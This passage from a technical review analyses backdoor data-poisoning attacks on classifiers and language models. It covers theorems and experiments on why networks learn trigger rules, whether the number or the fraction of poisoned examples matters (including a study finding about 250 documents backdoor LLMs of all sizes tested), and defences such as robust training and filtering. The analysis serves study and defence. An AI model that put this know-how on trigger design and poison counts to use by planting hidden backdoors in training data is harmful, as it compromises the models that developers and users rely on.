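Zero capacity rules out only backdoors that leave clean accuracy unchanged. Suppose clean data are uniform on the disc and an artificial patch replaces every class +1 input with one fixed point, 1° from the boundary on the +1 side. Tilting the line by just over 1° puts that point on the other side and misclassifies about 0.56% of clean inputs. If 1% of the training data are patched inputs labelled −1, the true line has a training error of 1% and the tilted line about 0.55%. Empirical risk minimisation therefore gives the tilted line, and the patch works every time. The attack fails by Manoj and Blum's definition, because no line fits a large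 training set perfectly, but few users would notice the loss of accuracy.

A flexible class can have spare capacity even when clean data fill the whole input space and leave no direction unused. For inputs between 0 and 1, Manoj and Blum consider classifiers whose label may change a limited number of times along the interval. If the true label changes once and the learner's class allows five changes, the capacity is at least 2, because each extra point uses two changes, one to switch to the other label and one to switch back.

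### How a margin constraint can expose poisoning

The attacks above rely on a learner that accepts any classifier with the fewest training errors. Theorem 6 covers a stricter learner, whose classifier must score every training example at least 1 in the direction of the given label, using a weight vector w no longer than 1/M, where M is the largest margin that any linear classifier achieves on clean data. If the attacker can move inputs by at most M and the training set contains enough clean and poisoned examples, no classifier meets both requirements.

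The proof is by contradiction. If such a classifier existed, then with enough examples it would also meet the same conditions on most new clean and patched inputs. Some input x would therefore score −1 or less before patching and +1 or more afterwards, a change of at least 2. But a shift of length at most M can change the score by at most M times the length of w, which is no more than 1, so no such classifier exists.

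For the clean data on a line, M is 1. The nearest clean inputs, at x₁ = 1 and x₁ = −1, require w₁ to be at least 1, and the limit on the length of w then forces w₂ to be zero. The only permitted weights are (1, 0), so a vertical trigger of any length has no effect on the classifier's output.

Theorem 6 therefore gives a warning sign that the data are poisoned, but it does not identify the poisoned examples. To use it, the learner has to know the margin of the clean data and be confident that a perfect fit would exist without the poisoning, because ordinary label noise would also prevent a perfect fit.

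### Robust training and filtering

A learner who knows which patches the attacker might use can train against all of them. The robust loss is the share of examples that the classifier gets wrong under at least one of these patches. Robust training tries to minimise this loss instead of the ordinary error.

Poisoned examples make a low robust loss hard to reach. In the plane, a robust classifier must label both (−2, 0) and (−2, 1) as −1, so it misclassifies the poisoned example at (−2, 1), which is labelled +1. A classifier that fits the poisoned example is not robust at (−2, 0). Manoj and Blum use this conflict in Theorem 14, where the learner keeps the classifier if its robust loss on the training set is low and otherwise rejects the data. Given enough data, the learner either obtains a classifier that resists the backdoor or detects the poisoning.

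They tested this on MNIST with a small neural network and an X in the top left corner as the trigger. Robust training allowed each pixel's brightness to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, a range that included the attacker's trigger. The table gives their results with 0 as the target digit.

| Poisoning fraction | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, robust training | Robust loss on training set, robust training | Clean test error, robust training |
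|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% | 2% |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 13% | 3% |
| 15% | 100% | 1% | 24% | 3% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 27% | 3% |
| 30% | 100% | 5% | 41% | 6% |

Robust training nearly eliminated the backdoor, even though the experiment could only approximate the robust loss and may not have had enough data for the theorem to apply. It was less effective at detecting poisoning when the poisoned fraction was low. The robust loss was 9% with no poisoning and 13% with 5% of the data poisoned, and a learner without a clean version of the data would struggle to tell the two cases apart.

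Many defences instead try to find and delete the poisoned examples. Manoj and Blum prove that, under their assumptions, filtering the data well enough for robust training to work is almost equivalent to learning a robust classifier from the poisoned data. After filtering, a learner can obtain a robust classifier by minimising the robust loss on the remaining data. This works with up to a third of the data poisoned.

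For the other direction, suppose a learner can produce robust classifiers from poisoned data. One can then split the training set at random into two halves, train a robust classifier on each, and use it to check the other half, deleting every example whose label disagrees with the prediction. A robust classifier gives poisoned inputs their true label, so its predictions disagree with nearly all of the poisoned labels. If 1,000 of 10,000 examples are poisoned and the classifiers give the true label to 99% of both clean and poisoned inputs, this removes about 990 poisoned examples and 90 clean ones. The proof allows up to a sixth of the data to be poisoned, but requires a learner that tolerates twice the actual fraction, because a random half may contain more than half of the poisoned examples.

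A defence that never deletes any data therefore solves the filtering problem indirectly. The two tasks are equivalent in how much data they need. This equivalence extends to computing time only if the learner can minimise the robust loss efficiently, as it can for linear classifiers with suitable sets of patches. It also requires the defender to know the possible patches, so it gives no guarantee against a trigger that the defender did not anticipate.

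### From capacity to trained models

Wang and colleagues object that memorization capacity does not measure how effective a given attack is. A capacity of 1 means that some patch works, but two patches that both work may need very different amounts of data. Peinemann and colleagues point out that the necessity result assumes two roughly balanced classes, so it does not directly cover tasks such as recognising ten digits.

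The theorems are even harder to apply to neural networks. Manoj and Blum acknowledge that VC dimension does not explain why neural networks perform well on new data. Their proofs use it to infer low error on new clean and patched inputs from a perfect fit on the training set, so that step gives little guidance for large networks.

VC dimension gives a sharper answer in a related problem, where an attacker alters a finished classifier. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), the attacker changes the classifier's behavior on one randomly chosen input but almost nowhere else, and a defender tries to detect that input. With unlimited computing power, VC dimension essentially determines whether the defender can succeed. With limited computing power, any class of classifiers that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently, but the reverse does not hold. Decision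 trees of moderate size are easier to defend than to learn.

In data poisoning, the learned classifier also depends on which poisoned examples are in the training set. Suppose the attacker adds only one example to the earlier clean data on a line, at (−1, 1) with label +1. Any ratio w₂/w₁ above 1 then fits the training set. A ratio of 4 gives a complete backdoor, but a ratio of 1.5 flips only the triggered inputs whose original x₁ was above −1.5, which is a quarter of class −1 if its inputs are evenly spread. Both classifiers belong to the same model class and make no training errors, so the training procedure determines which one the learner returns.

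## Why does training find the trigger rule?

A model can fit its poisoned training examples by memorising each one separately. It would then give the attacker's label to those examples but classify new triggered inputs correctly, so the attack would fail. Many models have enough capacity either to memorise the examples or to learn the trigger rule, so capacity alone doesn't explain why training usually finds the rule.

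Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) show in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that poisoned examples teach a network something general. They put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, gave those images a single label and trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data. They then tested each poisoned image on the networks that had not trained on it. The more of the other poisoned images a network had seen, the more strongly it favoured the attacker's label. Memorising those other images would not have this effect. Results on clean images stayed the same. A random half of the data contains about 250 of the 500 poisoned images, give or take a few dozen, so the experiment covers only a narrow range of poisoned-image counts.

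### Shared gradients

Most training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Take a linear classifier with score w·x and logistic loss, and let +1 be the attacker's label. Write a poisoned input as zᵢ + η, where zᵢ is the original input. A gradient step on this example changes w by a multiple of gᵢ(zᵢ + η), where gᵢ is the probability that the classifier still gives to the other label. Over k poisoned examples, the changes add up to:

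Σ gᵢ(zᵢ + η) = (Σ gᵢ) η + Σ gᵢ zᵢ

If training starts from zero weights, every gᵢ is ½. The trigger then receives a push of k/2 in one direction, while the original inputs push in many directions and partly cancel. A hundred unrelated vectors of length 10 add up to a vector of length about 100, not the 1,000 they would reach if they all pointed the same way. The originals share some features because they all come from the attacked class, but many more clean examples of that class push the weights on those features the other way.

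To see where training ends up, suppose a classifier already scores every original input at −1, and training must raise the poisoned ones to +1. Suppose also that clean data hold the weights for the class in place. What remains of each original is a part of length r that no other input shares, perpendicular to the others and to the trigger. With squared loss, gradient descent converges to the smallest change in the weights that fits all the poisoned examples. The score of a new triggered input is then:

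−1 + 2ks² / (r² + ks²)

It becomes positive when ks² exceeds r². The table uses r = 10 and s = 1. The middle columns give the squared length the extra weights would have if the classifier used only the unique parts of the examples or only the trigger.

| Poisoned examples k | Extra weights, memorising only | Extra weights, trigger only | Score of a new triggered input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 4 | −0.82 |
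| 100 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 4 | +0.82 |

Each additional poisoned example adds to what the classifier would have to memorise, but a single weight on the trigger can fit them all. The classifier therefore mostly memorises when there are 10 poisoned examples and mostly learns the trigger rule when there are 1,000.

The same argument applies to a deep network, with gradients in place of inputs. A small training step on one input changes the network's output on another in proportion to the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at the two inputs. The network therefore learns the trigger rule from poisoned examples when the trigger gives their gradients a shared component.

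### Triggers that differ between inputs

If each input gets its own trigger in an unrelated direction, the triggers cancel out, as the rest of the input does. In the linear calculation, the score of a new triggered input stays at −1 no matter how many examples the attacker poisons. The classifier can still fit the training set, but only by memorising it.

Deep networks can also learn a trigger whose pattern changes from image to image. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) tested nine attacks, including one called Dynamic that uses a different pattern for each image. A network fitted Dynamic's poisoned images almost perfectly within two passes through the data, and the paper notes that this attack can succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned examples. Although their pixels differ, the patterns presumably have something in common that the network's early layers can detect.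 The trigger only has to be constant in its effect inside the network.

Kaneko's language models show the opposite case. They learned a hidden condition that depended on one position in the input, but did not learn one that used a fully random key. With such a key, no single position predicts the reply, so the training updates for any one position should cancel out across examples. A single rule covered all the poisoned examples in both cases, but the examples gave gradient descent a consistent direction towards that rule only when it depended on one position.

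### A race between the trigger and natural features

In a linear classifier, the features are fixed in advance. *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li and Liu, 2024) studies a two-layer network that has to learn its features. In the paper's model, each image consists of several patches. One patch contains a class feature, which is one of K perpendicular vectors with a sign that gives the class. Another contains strong noise, and the rest contain weak noise. The attacker replaces a weak-noise patch with the trigger η and changes the label.

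The network applies filters to every patch and adds up the results after passing them through a function that is cubic for small responses. Let g be one filter's response to the trigger. Early in training, it grows at the rate:

dg/dt ≈ ½ρs²g²

Growth therefore speeds up as the response g rises, so most of the learning time passes while g is still small. The learning time is about 2/(ρs²g(0)). The initial response g(0) comes from random weights and is proportional to s, so the learning time is proportional to 1/(ρs³). For a natural feature of length 1 that appears in a fraction 1/K of the images, the learning time is proportional to K.

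The network thus learns the trigger before the natural features if ρs³K is well above 1. With K = 100, each natural feature appears in 1% of the images, so a trigger in only 1% of the images is as common as any one of them. A trigger of length 1 would then be learned as fast as the natural features, and one of length 2 about eight times as fast.

The same formula gives a time proportional to n/r³ for learning noise that is unique to one image, where r is the length of the noise. Learning the trigger is therefore faster than memorising when ks³ exceeds r³. The comparison for the linear classifier was the same, but with squares instead of cubes. Under Li and Liu's assumptions, memorising is slower than learning the natural features, so a trigger that is learned faster than those features is also learned faster than the noise.

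The false labels keep the network's response to the trigger strong later in training. A poisoned image still contains a feature of its true class. As the network learns that feature, it starts to classify the image correctly, which counts as an error because the image carries the attacker's label. Training then strengthens the response to the trigger until it outweighs the feature. Li and Liu prove that, under their conditions, the network eventually classifies clean inputs correctly but gives triggered ones the attacker's label.

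Those conditions are far from practice. The trigger must be perpendicular to every natural feature, and the number of values in each patch must grow faster than the square of the number of training images. For 10,000 images, that suggests more than 100 million values per patch. The theorem also requires ρs²K to be large. When the trigger's length is greater than 1, this is stricter than the condition from the learning times.

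Li and Liu's experiments agree qualitatively with the theory. On CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned, the loss on poisoned data fell faster than the loss on clean data during the first five epochs. The gradient of the average poisoned loss was also larger than that of the average clean loss, as one would expect if the gradients of poisoned examples point in similar directions. However, the poisoned images all had one label, while the clean images had ten, so the clean gradients would partly cancel for that reason alone. Comparing the poisoned images with clean images of a single class would be a fairer test.

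On MNIST with 10,000 training images, Li and Liu measured how long attack success took to stay above 95%. Raising ρ from 2% to 10% halved this time. The formula gives a fall to one fifth, so it correctly predicts the direction of the effect in a real network but not its size.

### Early fitting

Li and colleagues measured learning speed across a wider range of attacks. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 and recorded the average training loss separately for clean and poisoned images. For all nine attacks, the loss on poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on clean images in the first few epochs. For six attacks, it was almost zero after two epochs. The three slower attacks included two that work on a network's internal features. In general, the loss on poisoned images fell faster for attacks with higher success rates and when more of the data was poisoned.

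They conclude that the backdoor is an easier task than ordinary classification. Poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 must have helped, because that is as many images as a whole class. But an attack can succeed without such a high fraction. In a separate test of six attacks, four had success rates near 100% with only 0.5% of the training data poisoned.

Low training loss alone does not show whether a network has learned a rule or memorised examples. Li and colleagues' defence provides better evidence. It first separates poisoned from clean examples by how fast the network learns them. Whenever an example's loss falls below 0.5, training pushes it back up, but the loss on poisoned examples tends to stay below this limit anyway because they are so easy to fit. The defence then takes the 1% of examples with the lowest loss and trains the network to do worse on them, while it continues to learn from the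 rest.

If 10% of the data are poisoned, that 1% contains at most a tenth of the poisoned examples. The rest stay in the training set and continue to reinforce the backdoor. Yet attack success fell to about the level of chance, and Li and colleagues report that the method works even with 50% poisoned. If the network had memorised each example separately, reversing what it learned from a few would have left the others intact. The result makes sense if the network's responses to all the poisoned examples depend on the same weights.

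### Simplicity and shortcuts

Researchers often explain early fitting by simplicity bias, the tendency of trained models to rely on simple features that predict the labels. They call such a feature a shortcut if the designers did not want the model to use it. For example, a network might recognise cows by the grass around them. A trigger is a nearly ideal shortcut because it looks similar in every poisoned example and always comes with the same label.

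*Backdoor Learning Curves* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2021) seems to conflict with this. It finds that a model must make its decision function considerably more complex to learn a backdoor, and that strong regularisation can prevent the model from learning it.

They multiply the loss on poisoned training examples by a weight β and raise β from 0 to 1. The backdoor learning curve shows how the loss on triggered test inputs changes along the way. Its slope at β = 0 measures how readily a clean model starts to learn the backdoor:

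slope = −∇L_test · H⁻¹ · ∇L_poison

Here ∇L_test and ∇L_poison are the gradients of the loss on triggered test inputs and on poisoned training examples. The matrix H describes how sharply the training loss curves as the weights change. As in the shared-gradient calculation, the slope is steep only if the two gradients point in similar directions.

The formula also explains why regularisation can stop a backdoor without much harm to clean accuracy. A penalty (λ/2)|w|² adds λ to the curvature in every direction. If clean data do not vary along the trigger, all the curvature there comes from λ, so doubling λ halves the initial response to the trigger. The same increase has little effect in directions where clean data vary a lot. Cinà and colleagues tested linear classifiers and support vector machines on pairs of image classes, and two deep networks on ten classes. They report a range of settings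 in which models resisted the backdoor and stayed accurate on clean data.

A classifier with a trigger rule is more complex than one that ignores the poisoned examples, but simpler than one that memorises a thousand of them individually. Mild regularisation can favour the rule over memorising, while strong regularisation can prevent the model from fitting the poisoned examples at all.

Simplicity is also hard to define independently of learning. A rule about a faint pattern spread across a whole picture may look complicated to a person but be easy for a network to learn. Unless researchers specify in advance what counts as simple, they risk calling a trigger simple only because the network learned it. The gradient calculations are easier to test because they predict how the outcome depends on k, s and the rest of the input.

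### Low interference

A backdoor also has to preserve the model's predictions on ordinary inputs. *Understanding Backdoor Attacks through the Adaptability Hypothesis* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposes that in an effective attack, adding poisoned data hardly changes the model's predictions on original data points far from the poisoned ones. The paper derives this hypothesis from kernel models, which base each prediction on similarity to the training examples, and reports experiments on image benchmarks that support it for deep networks.

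For example, suppose a kernel smoother gives each training example weight exp(−D²/2h²), where D is its distance from the input and h is a fixed width. Suppose also that the trigger has length s and points in a degenerate direction, one in which clean data don't vary. Adding the trigger to two clean inputs leaves the distance between them unchanged. Adding it to only one increases their squared distance by s², so a clean example's weight is multiplied by exp(−s²/2h²) when the input has the trigger.

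If the attacker poisons a random sample of the data, the odds of the attacker's answer over the clean one are roughly:

triggered input: ρ/(1 − ρ) × exp(s²/2h²)

clean input: ρ/(1 − ρ) × exp(−s²/2h²)

With ρ = 1% and s = 4h, the attacker's answer gets 97% of the weight on triggered inputs and about 0.0003% on clean ones.

The calculation also shows why constant triggers are effective. If each input has its own trigger in an unrelated direction, the squared distance between two triggered inputs grows by 2s², while the squared distance between a triggered input and a clean one grows by only s². A new triggered input is then closer to the clean examples than to the poisoned ones, and longer triggers make the attack less effective. A kernel on raw pixels therefore cannot explain why the Dynamic attack succeeds, though a kernel on a network's internal features might.

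Low interference can explain why a backdoor leaves clean predictions unchanged, but not why the trigger works on new inputs. A network that memorised every poisoned example would also leave predictions unchanged on clean inputs far from those examples. Under this hypothesis, the backdoor extends to new inputs because a constant trigger makes them resemble the poisoned ones.

### Where the explanations make different predictions

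These accounts overlap, but they disagree on how much longer a trigger must be when the attacker poisons less data. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, study this question by comparing a linear classifier with a quadratic neuron, whose score is:

w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

Here β is the strength of the quadratic term, and u is a direction in input space. The linear classifier represents lazy learning, in which a model's features stay fixed during training. The quadratic neuron represents feature learning, so u is chosen to point towards the trigger, adjusted for the variance of the data in each direction.

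In the linear classifier, as in the earlier least-squares example with a short trigger, the trigger's effect on the score is proportional to ρs². In the quadratic neuron, training makes β proportional to ρs², and the effect on a triggered input is proportional to ρs⁴. As ρ falls, the trigger length s must therefore grow like ρ^(−1/2) to keep the effect constant in the linear case, but only like ρ^(−1/4) in the quadratic one.

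The table shows how much longer the trigger must be, according to the other calculations above, if ρ falls from 1% to 0.01%. For Li and Liu's network, it shows the length needed to keep the same learning time.

| Model | How trigger length depends on ρ | Increase in length |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | ρ^(−1/2) | 10 times |
| Li and Liu's network, from learning times | ρ^(−1/3) | 4.6 times |
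| Quadratic neuron | ρ^(−1/4) | 3.2 times |
| Kernel smoothing | √(ln((1 − ρ)/ρ)) | 1.4 times |

Kernel smoothing also has fixed features, but it needs the smallest increase. The steep ρ^(−1/2) law comes from responding to the trigger linearly, and therefore not from fixed features alone. Kernel smoothing's weakness is that it learns slowly when inputs have many dimensions.

Seddik and Seddik estimated the means and covariances of pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. They then trained both models on Gaussian samples with those statistics. The required trigger lengths closely followed the two predicted laws. With the MNIST statistics, ρ = 0.5% and a trigger of length 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on the quadratic neuron and 15% of the time on the linear classifier. These results test the formulas but are weak evidence about real images,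 because the inputs were Gaussian.

The comparison also gives the quadratic neuron a direction based on the trigger, so it cannot show that training would find that direction. But when Seddik and Seddik trained the direction u by gradient descent along with the other weights, its overlap with the trigger was between 60% and 95% of the maximum. They also trained a neural network with its features either frozen or free to change, and the network with free features needed a shorter trigger at every poisoning fraction, on synthetic data and on all three image datasets.

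This supports the idea that networks build a detector for the trigger during training. It does not establish the exponent of −1/4 for deep networks, because that value comes from the neuron's quadratic term. (Seddik and Seddik also write that triggers in high-variance directions are cheaper, but their formula implies the reverse, in agreement with the earlier results on trigger direction.)

Stronger regularisation strengthens the preference for simple functions, so an account based only on that preference might predict that it always helps the model learn the trigger rule. The gradient account predicts that it helps only while the model still has to fit the poisoned examples, which agrees better with Cinà and colleagues' results.

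### Is a trigger different from a natural feature?

Through these mechanisms, a network learns from any pattern that consistently accompanies a label, whether or not an attacker put it there. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack.

They illustrate this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures and left the labels correct. Networks trained on this data became more likely to classify any picture as a cat when a hat was added. But a cat in a hat is a plausible photograph, and a dataset could contain many of them by chance. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can likewise make a network trained on the unmodified dataset classify the picture as "tennis ball".

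Li and Liu argue that triggers differ from spurious features, which are natural patterns that happen to accompany a label. In the attacks they study, the poisoned examples are few, their labels are false, and the trigger appears only on examples from outside the target class. In the hat example, the labels are correct and the attacker changes only members of the target class, so these differences are not essential to a backdoor. Someone who sees only the training set also cannot always tell which labels are false.

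Detecting poisoned examples therefore requires an assumption. Some methods rely on the assumption that poisoned examples form a separate group inside the network, or that the trigger is small. Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. For a given feature, let G(j) be the network's average output for the training-set label on examples with that feature, after training on j other examples that have it. The feature's strength at j is G(j + 1) − G(j), the effect of adding one more such example. If k examples are poisoned, they assume that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that appears in k examples when j is a chosen fraction of k, such as half.

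They reason that a successful attack must raise G from a low value with no poisoned examples to a high value with k of them, so the trigger must be strong at some number in between. They also expect the trigger to be the strongest feature, since any stronger feature would make a better trigger. To find the strongest feature, they train many networks on random parts of the data and estimate how much each training example affects the output on every other example. They then search for a group of examples that strongly reinforce one another, as examples with shared gradients should, and delete the examples that turn up most often.

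The assumption held in seven of the eight test settings on CIFAR-10. In the eighth, 5% of the data was poisoned and falsely labelled. Random halves of the data contained enough poisoned examples for the attack to succeed, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of half solved the problem.

Khaddaj and colleagues deleted the suspected examples, retrained the networks and tested them on triggered images. The retrained networks classified 83% to 85% of these images correctly in all eight settings, compared with 11% to 76% without the defence. Accuracy on clean images fell by about 1.5 to 3 points. A rival method is based on the assumption that training on poisoned examples does not improve accuracy on clean ones. It did slightly better in six settings but worse in two attacks with correct labels, where that assumption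 is less plausible. In one of these attacks, its accuracy on triggered images was 71%, compared with 85% for Khaddaj and colleagues' method.

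## Is it the number or the fraction of poisoned examples that matters?

If 100 of 10,000 training examples are poisoned, the poisoning fraction is 1%. Adding clean examples until there are 10 million lowers the fraction to 0.001% but leaves the number of poisoned examples at 100. Adding clean data therefore protects the model if the fraction ρ determines whether a backdoor works, but not if the number k does. In the second case, an attacker needs no more poisoned examples for a large training set than for a small one. Experiments that vary ρ at a fixed training set size n cannot show which one matters, because k changes in the same proportion.

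### What the earlier theorems imply

Wang and colleagues prove a bound on backdoor risk that contains the learning error R_m divided by ρ, the fraction of examples that are poisoned. With k poisoned examples out of n, ρ = k/n, so this term equals R_m · n/k. For a fixed k, the bound gets worse as n grows unless R_m falls at least as fast as 1/n. If R_m falls like n^(−1/2), k must grow faster than √n for this term to vanish, so a hundred times as much data calls for more than ten times as many poisoned examples.

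An upper bound cannot show that fewer examples would fail. Wang and colleagues leave open when an attack can succeed as ρ goes to zero, but they conjecture that it depends on the clean data and the learning algorithm. Their example is nearest-neighbour classification, where the most similar training examples vote on an input's label. Suppose 15 neighbours vote and the trigger moves inputs far from all clean data. Eight poisoned examples then win the vote on any triggered input, whatever n is. But statisticians usually let the number of voters grow with n. With √n voters, the attacker needs 51 poisoned examples when n is 10,000 and 501 when n is a million, so the number rises about tenfold while the fraction falls to about a tenth.

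Manoj and Blum had already proved in 2021 that a fixed number can be enough. Suppose clean data leave some direction unused and the trigger points along it. To fool the classifier on all but a fraction ε of triggered inputs, with probability 1 − δ, the attacker needs a number of poisoned examples of order

(VC + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where VC is the VC dimension of the learner's class of classifiers. The size of the clean training set does not appear, because VC theory's guarantee for new triggered inputs depends only on how many poisoned examples the classifier has fitted. Manoj and Blum point out that the poisoned fraction can be vanishingly small as long as the quantity is large enough.

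This agrees with the 1/ρ bound. When a perfect fit exists, the learning error on the whole mixture is roughly VC/n, ignoring logarithms. Dividing by k/n gives VC/k, which doesn't depend on n.

The upper limit on how many poisoned examples the attacker needs can still be large. For a linear classifier on the 784 pixels of a digit image, with ε and δ both 1%, it is about 79,000 multiplied by an unspecified constant, though a far smaller number may work.

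The fraction matters again when no classifier can fit both the clean and the poisoned data. In the earlier example of a disc of clean data, the backdoor required tilting the boundary by 1°, which misclassified about 0.56% of clean inputs. A learner that minimises training errors will tilt the boundary only if the poisoned examples outnumber the clean ones that the tilt misclassifies. With a million clean examples, the attacker needs about 5,600 poisoned ones, and the number grows in proportion to the clean data.

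### A single poisoned example

Peinemann and colleagues prove that one poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor in linear models and some neural networks. Earlier proofs of this kind assumed the attacker knew every training example. Their proof assumes the attacker knows the size of the training set, a limit on the length of the inputs, the learning algorithm and its settings, and a limit on the model's outputs.

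For linear classification, training minimises

½|w|² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y w·x)

where w is the weight vector, y is the label (+1 or −1) and C sets how much training errors count relative to the penalty on the weights. This C is unrelated to the constant in the risk bounds. All clean inputs have length at most R. The attacker adds one input x_p of length r in a random direction, labelled +1. Write τ for a limit on the cosine of the angle between x_p and any clean input, ignoring its sign. The theorem requires

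r > ½ (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

To prove this by contradiction, suppose the poisoned example scores below 1. At the end of training, w is C times a sum of labelled inputs, in which every example with a margin y w·x below 1 has full weight. The poisoned example therefore contributes Cr² to its own score, and each of the n clean examples subtracts at most CτRr. Its score is then at least Cr² − CnτRr, which exceeds 1 whenever r meets the condition. This contradicts the assumption, so the poisoned example must score at least 1. If clean scores never fall below −B, adding B times x_p to any input makes its score non-negative, and the classifier gives it the attacker's label.

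For n = 1,000, R = 1, C = 1 and τ = 0.1, the poisoned input must have length about 100, or about 100 times the length of the longest clean input. The test trigger is B times longer still. If x_p is perpendicular to all clean data, τ is zero and any length above 1 is enough. In that case, Peinemann and colleagues prove that the best poisoned and clean models give identical predictions on clean inputs.

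Under the theorem, one example can thus replace many, but for a fixed τ its length must grow in proportion to n. The condition is very conservative because it assumes that every clean example pulls against the poisoned one as strongly as possible. If the 1,000 pulls had random signs, they would add up to about 3 instead of 100, and a length of about 3.5 would be enough.

For linear regression, the attacker wants the model to output a particular number, so the theorem also assumes the attacker can query the trained model to adjust the trigger for each input.

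The result for neural networks applies to multi-layer networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. It assumes that the networks have no bias terms and start from random Gaussian weights, and that training changes each layer's weights only by a limited amount. The layers must also be very wide. If the inputs filled the unit ball in 784 dimensions, each layer would need on the order of 10 million units divided by the fourth power of a small error tolerance. Real images occupy a much smaller set, but Peinemann and colleagues still consider their results most relevant to very wide networks.

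Activating the backdoor relies on a special property of these networks: multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. For an input x and a large number α,

f(x + αx_p) = α f(x_p + x/α)

The network therefore responds to the triggered input as it would to a slightly disturbed copy of the poisoned example. If the output at x_p is at least 0.9 and changes by at most 10 per unit of distance nearby, inputs of length up to 1 need an α of about 11. The trigger works by swamping the original input, unlike a faint mark that leaves the picture recognisable.

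In experiments, the attack needed much less than the theorems require. Peinemann and colleagues tested it on five classification and two regression datasets, using ten random splits of each. With one poisoned example, the linear classifiers and the ReLU networks gave the attacker's label to every triggered test input. Performance on clean data fell slightly in some cases.

On Spambase, a dataset of word counts from about 2,000 emails, neither the poisoned input nor the trigger was longer than the longest clean input. The theorem would require more than 1,000 times that length if one chooses τ to hold for all emails with 99% probability. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned input was also within the normal range, but the trigger was about four times as long as the longest clean image. The group did not study whether a filter for unusual inputs would catch the attack.

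### How a count can be enough

A small calculation shows what decides between number and fraction. Suppose clean data never use the trigger's coordinate, so only the k poisoned examples affect the weight v on it. Let c be the change in output that these examples need, and hold the other weights fixed. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, then minimises

k(c − vs)² + λv²

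The solution is vs = c · ks²/(ks² + λ), so the model makes a fraction ks²/(ks² + λ) of the needed change. This fraction does not include n. Clean examples contribute nothing to it because their trigger coordinate is always zero.

That result uses the sum of the losses over all examples. If the trainer averages the losses and keeps the penalty fixed, the first term is divided by n. The share becomes ks²/(ks² + nλ) = ρs²/(ρs² + λ), so it depends on the fraction ρ. The table uses s = 1, with λ = 1 for the summed loss and λ = 0.001 for the averaged loss, so the two shares are equal at n = 1,000.

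| Training examples n | k = 10, summed | k = 10, averaged | k = 100, summed | k = 100, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 91% | 91% | 99% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 91% | 9% | 99% | 50% |
| 10,000,000 | 91% | 0.1% | 99% | 1% |

Peinemann and colleagues sum the losses, so a fixed length is enough in an unused direction. With an averaged loss and a fixed penalty, the required length would grow like √n, so a length of 1 would become about 32 for n = 1,000.

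The fraction of poisoned examples can also matter when clean examples contain the trigger. If m clean examples contain it and have their correct outputs, the share of the needed change becomes ks²/((k + m)s² + λ). Suppose the trigger is a word that occurs in one clean document in 100,000. A hundred poisoned documents then make 98% of the needed change when n is 100,000, but only about half when n is 10 million, because 100 clean documents now contain the word too. The fraction that matters is the fraction of examples with the trigger that are poisoned. For a string that never occurs in clean text, that fraction is 100% however large the dataset.

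Large language models see most training data only once, and each training step averages the loss over a small batch, not the whole dataset. Extra clean data add more steps but do not shrink the steps that contain poisoned examples, so training resembles minimizing the summed loss. The resemblance is imperfect because trainers often use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, a weight that receives no other updates falls to 37% of its value after about 33,000 steps. Over much longer runs, how often poisoned examples appear would matter as well as how many there are.

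Li and Liu's formula for learning time is also consistent with the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters, rather than the fraction. The time is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the poisoned fraction, so the network should process the same number of poisoned examples before it learns the trigger, whatever the value of ρ. In their digit experiment, however, it processed 2.5 times as many at ρ = 10% as at ρ = 2%.

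### Language models trained from scratch

The largest direct test is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each combination of model and dataset size, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained with three random seeds per poison count, for 72 models in all.

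The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The group had each model continue 300 test texts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A value of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. The group counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

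With 250 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200, but it failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor also appeared at similar points in training. Plotted against the number of poisoned documents seen so far, the success curves for different model sizes lay close together, especially in the runs with 500 documents.

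Since 100 poisoned documents always failed and 250 always worked, the number required changed by at most a factor of 2.5 while the data size n grew 43-fold. This rules out growth in proportion to n, or even to √n, which grew by a factor of 6.6. The fifth root of n grew by a factor of only 2.1, so the end results alone cannot rule out growth at that rate.

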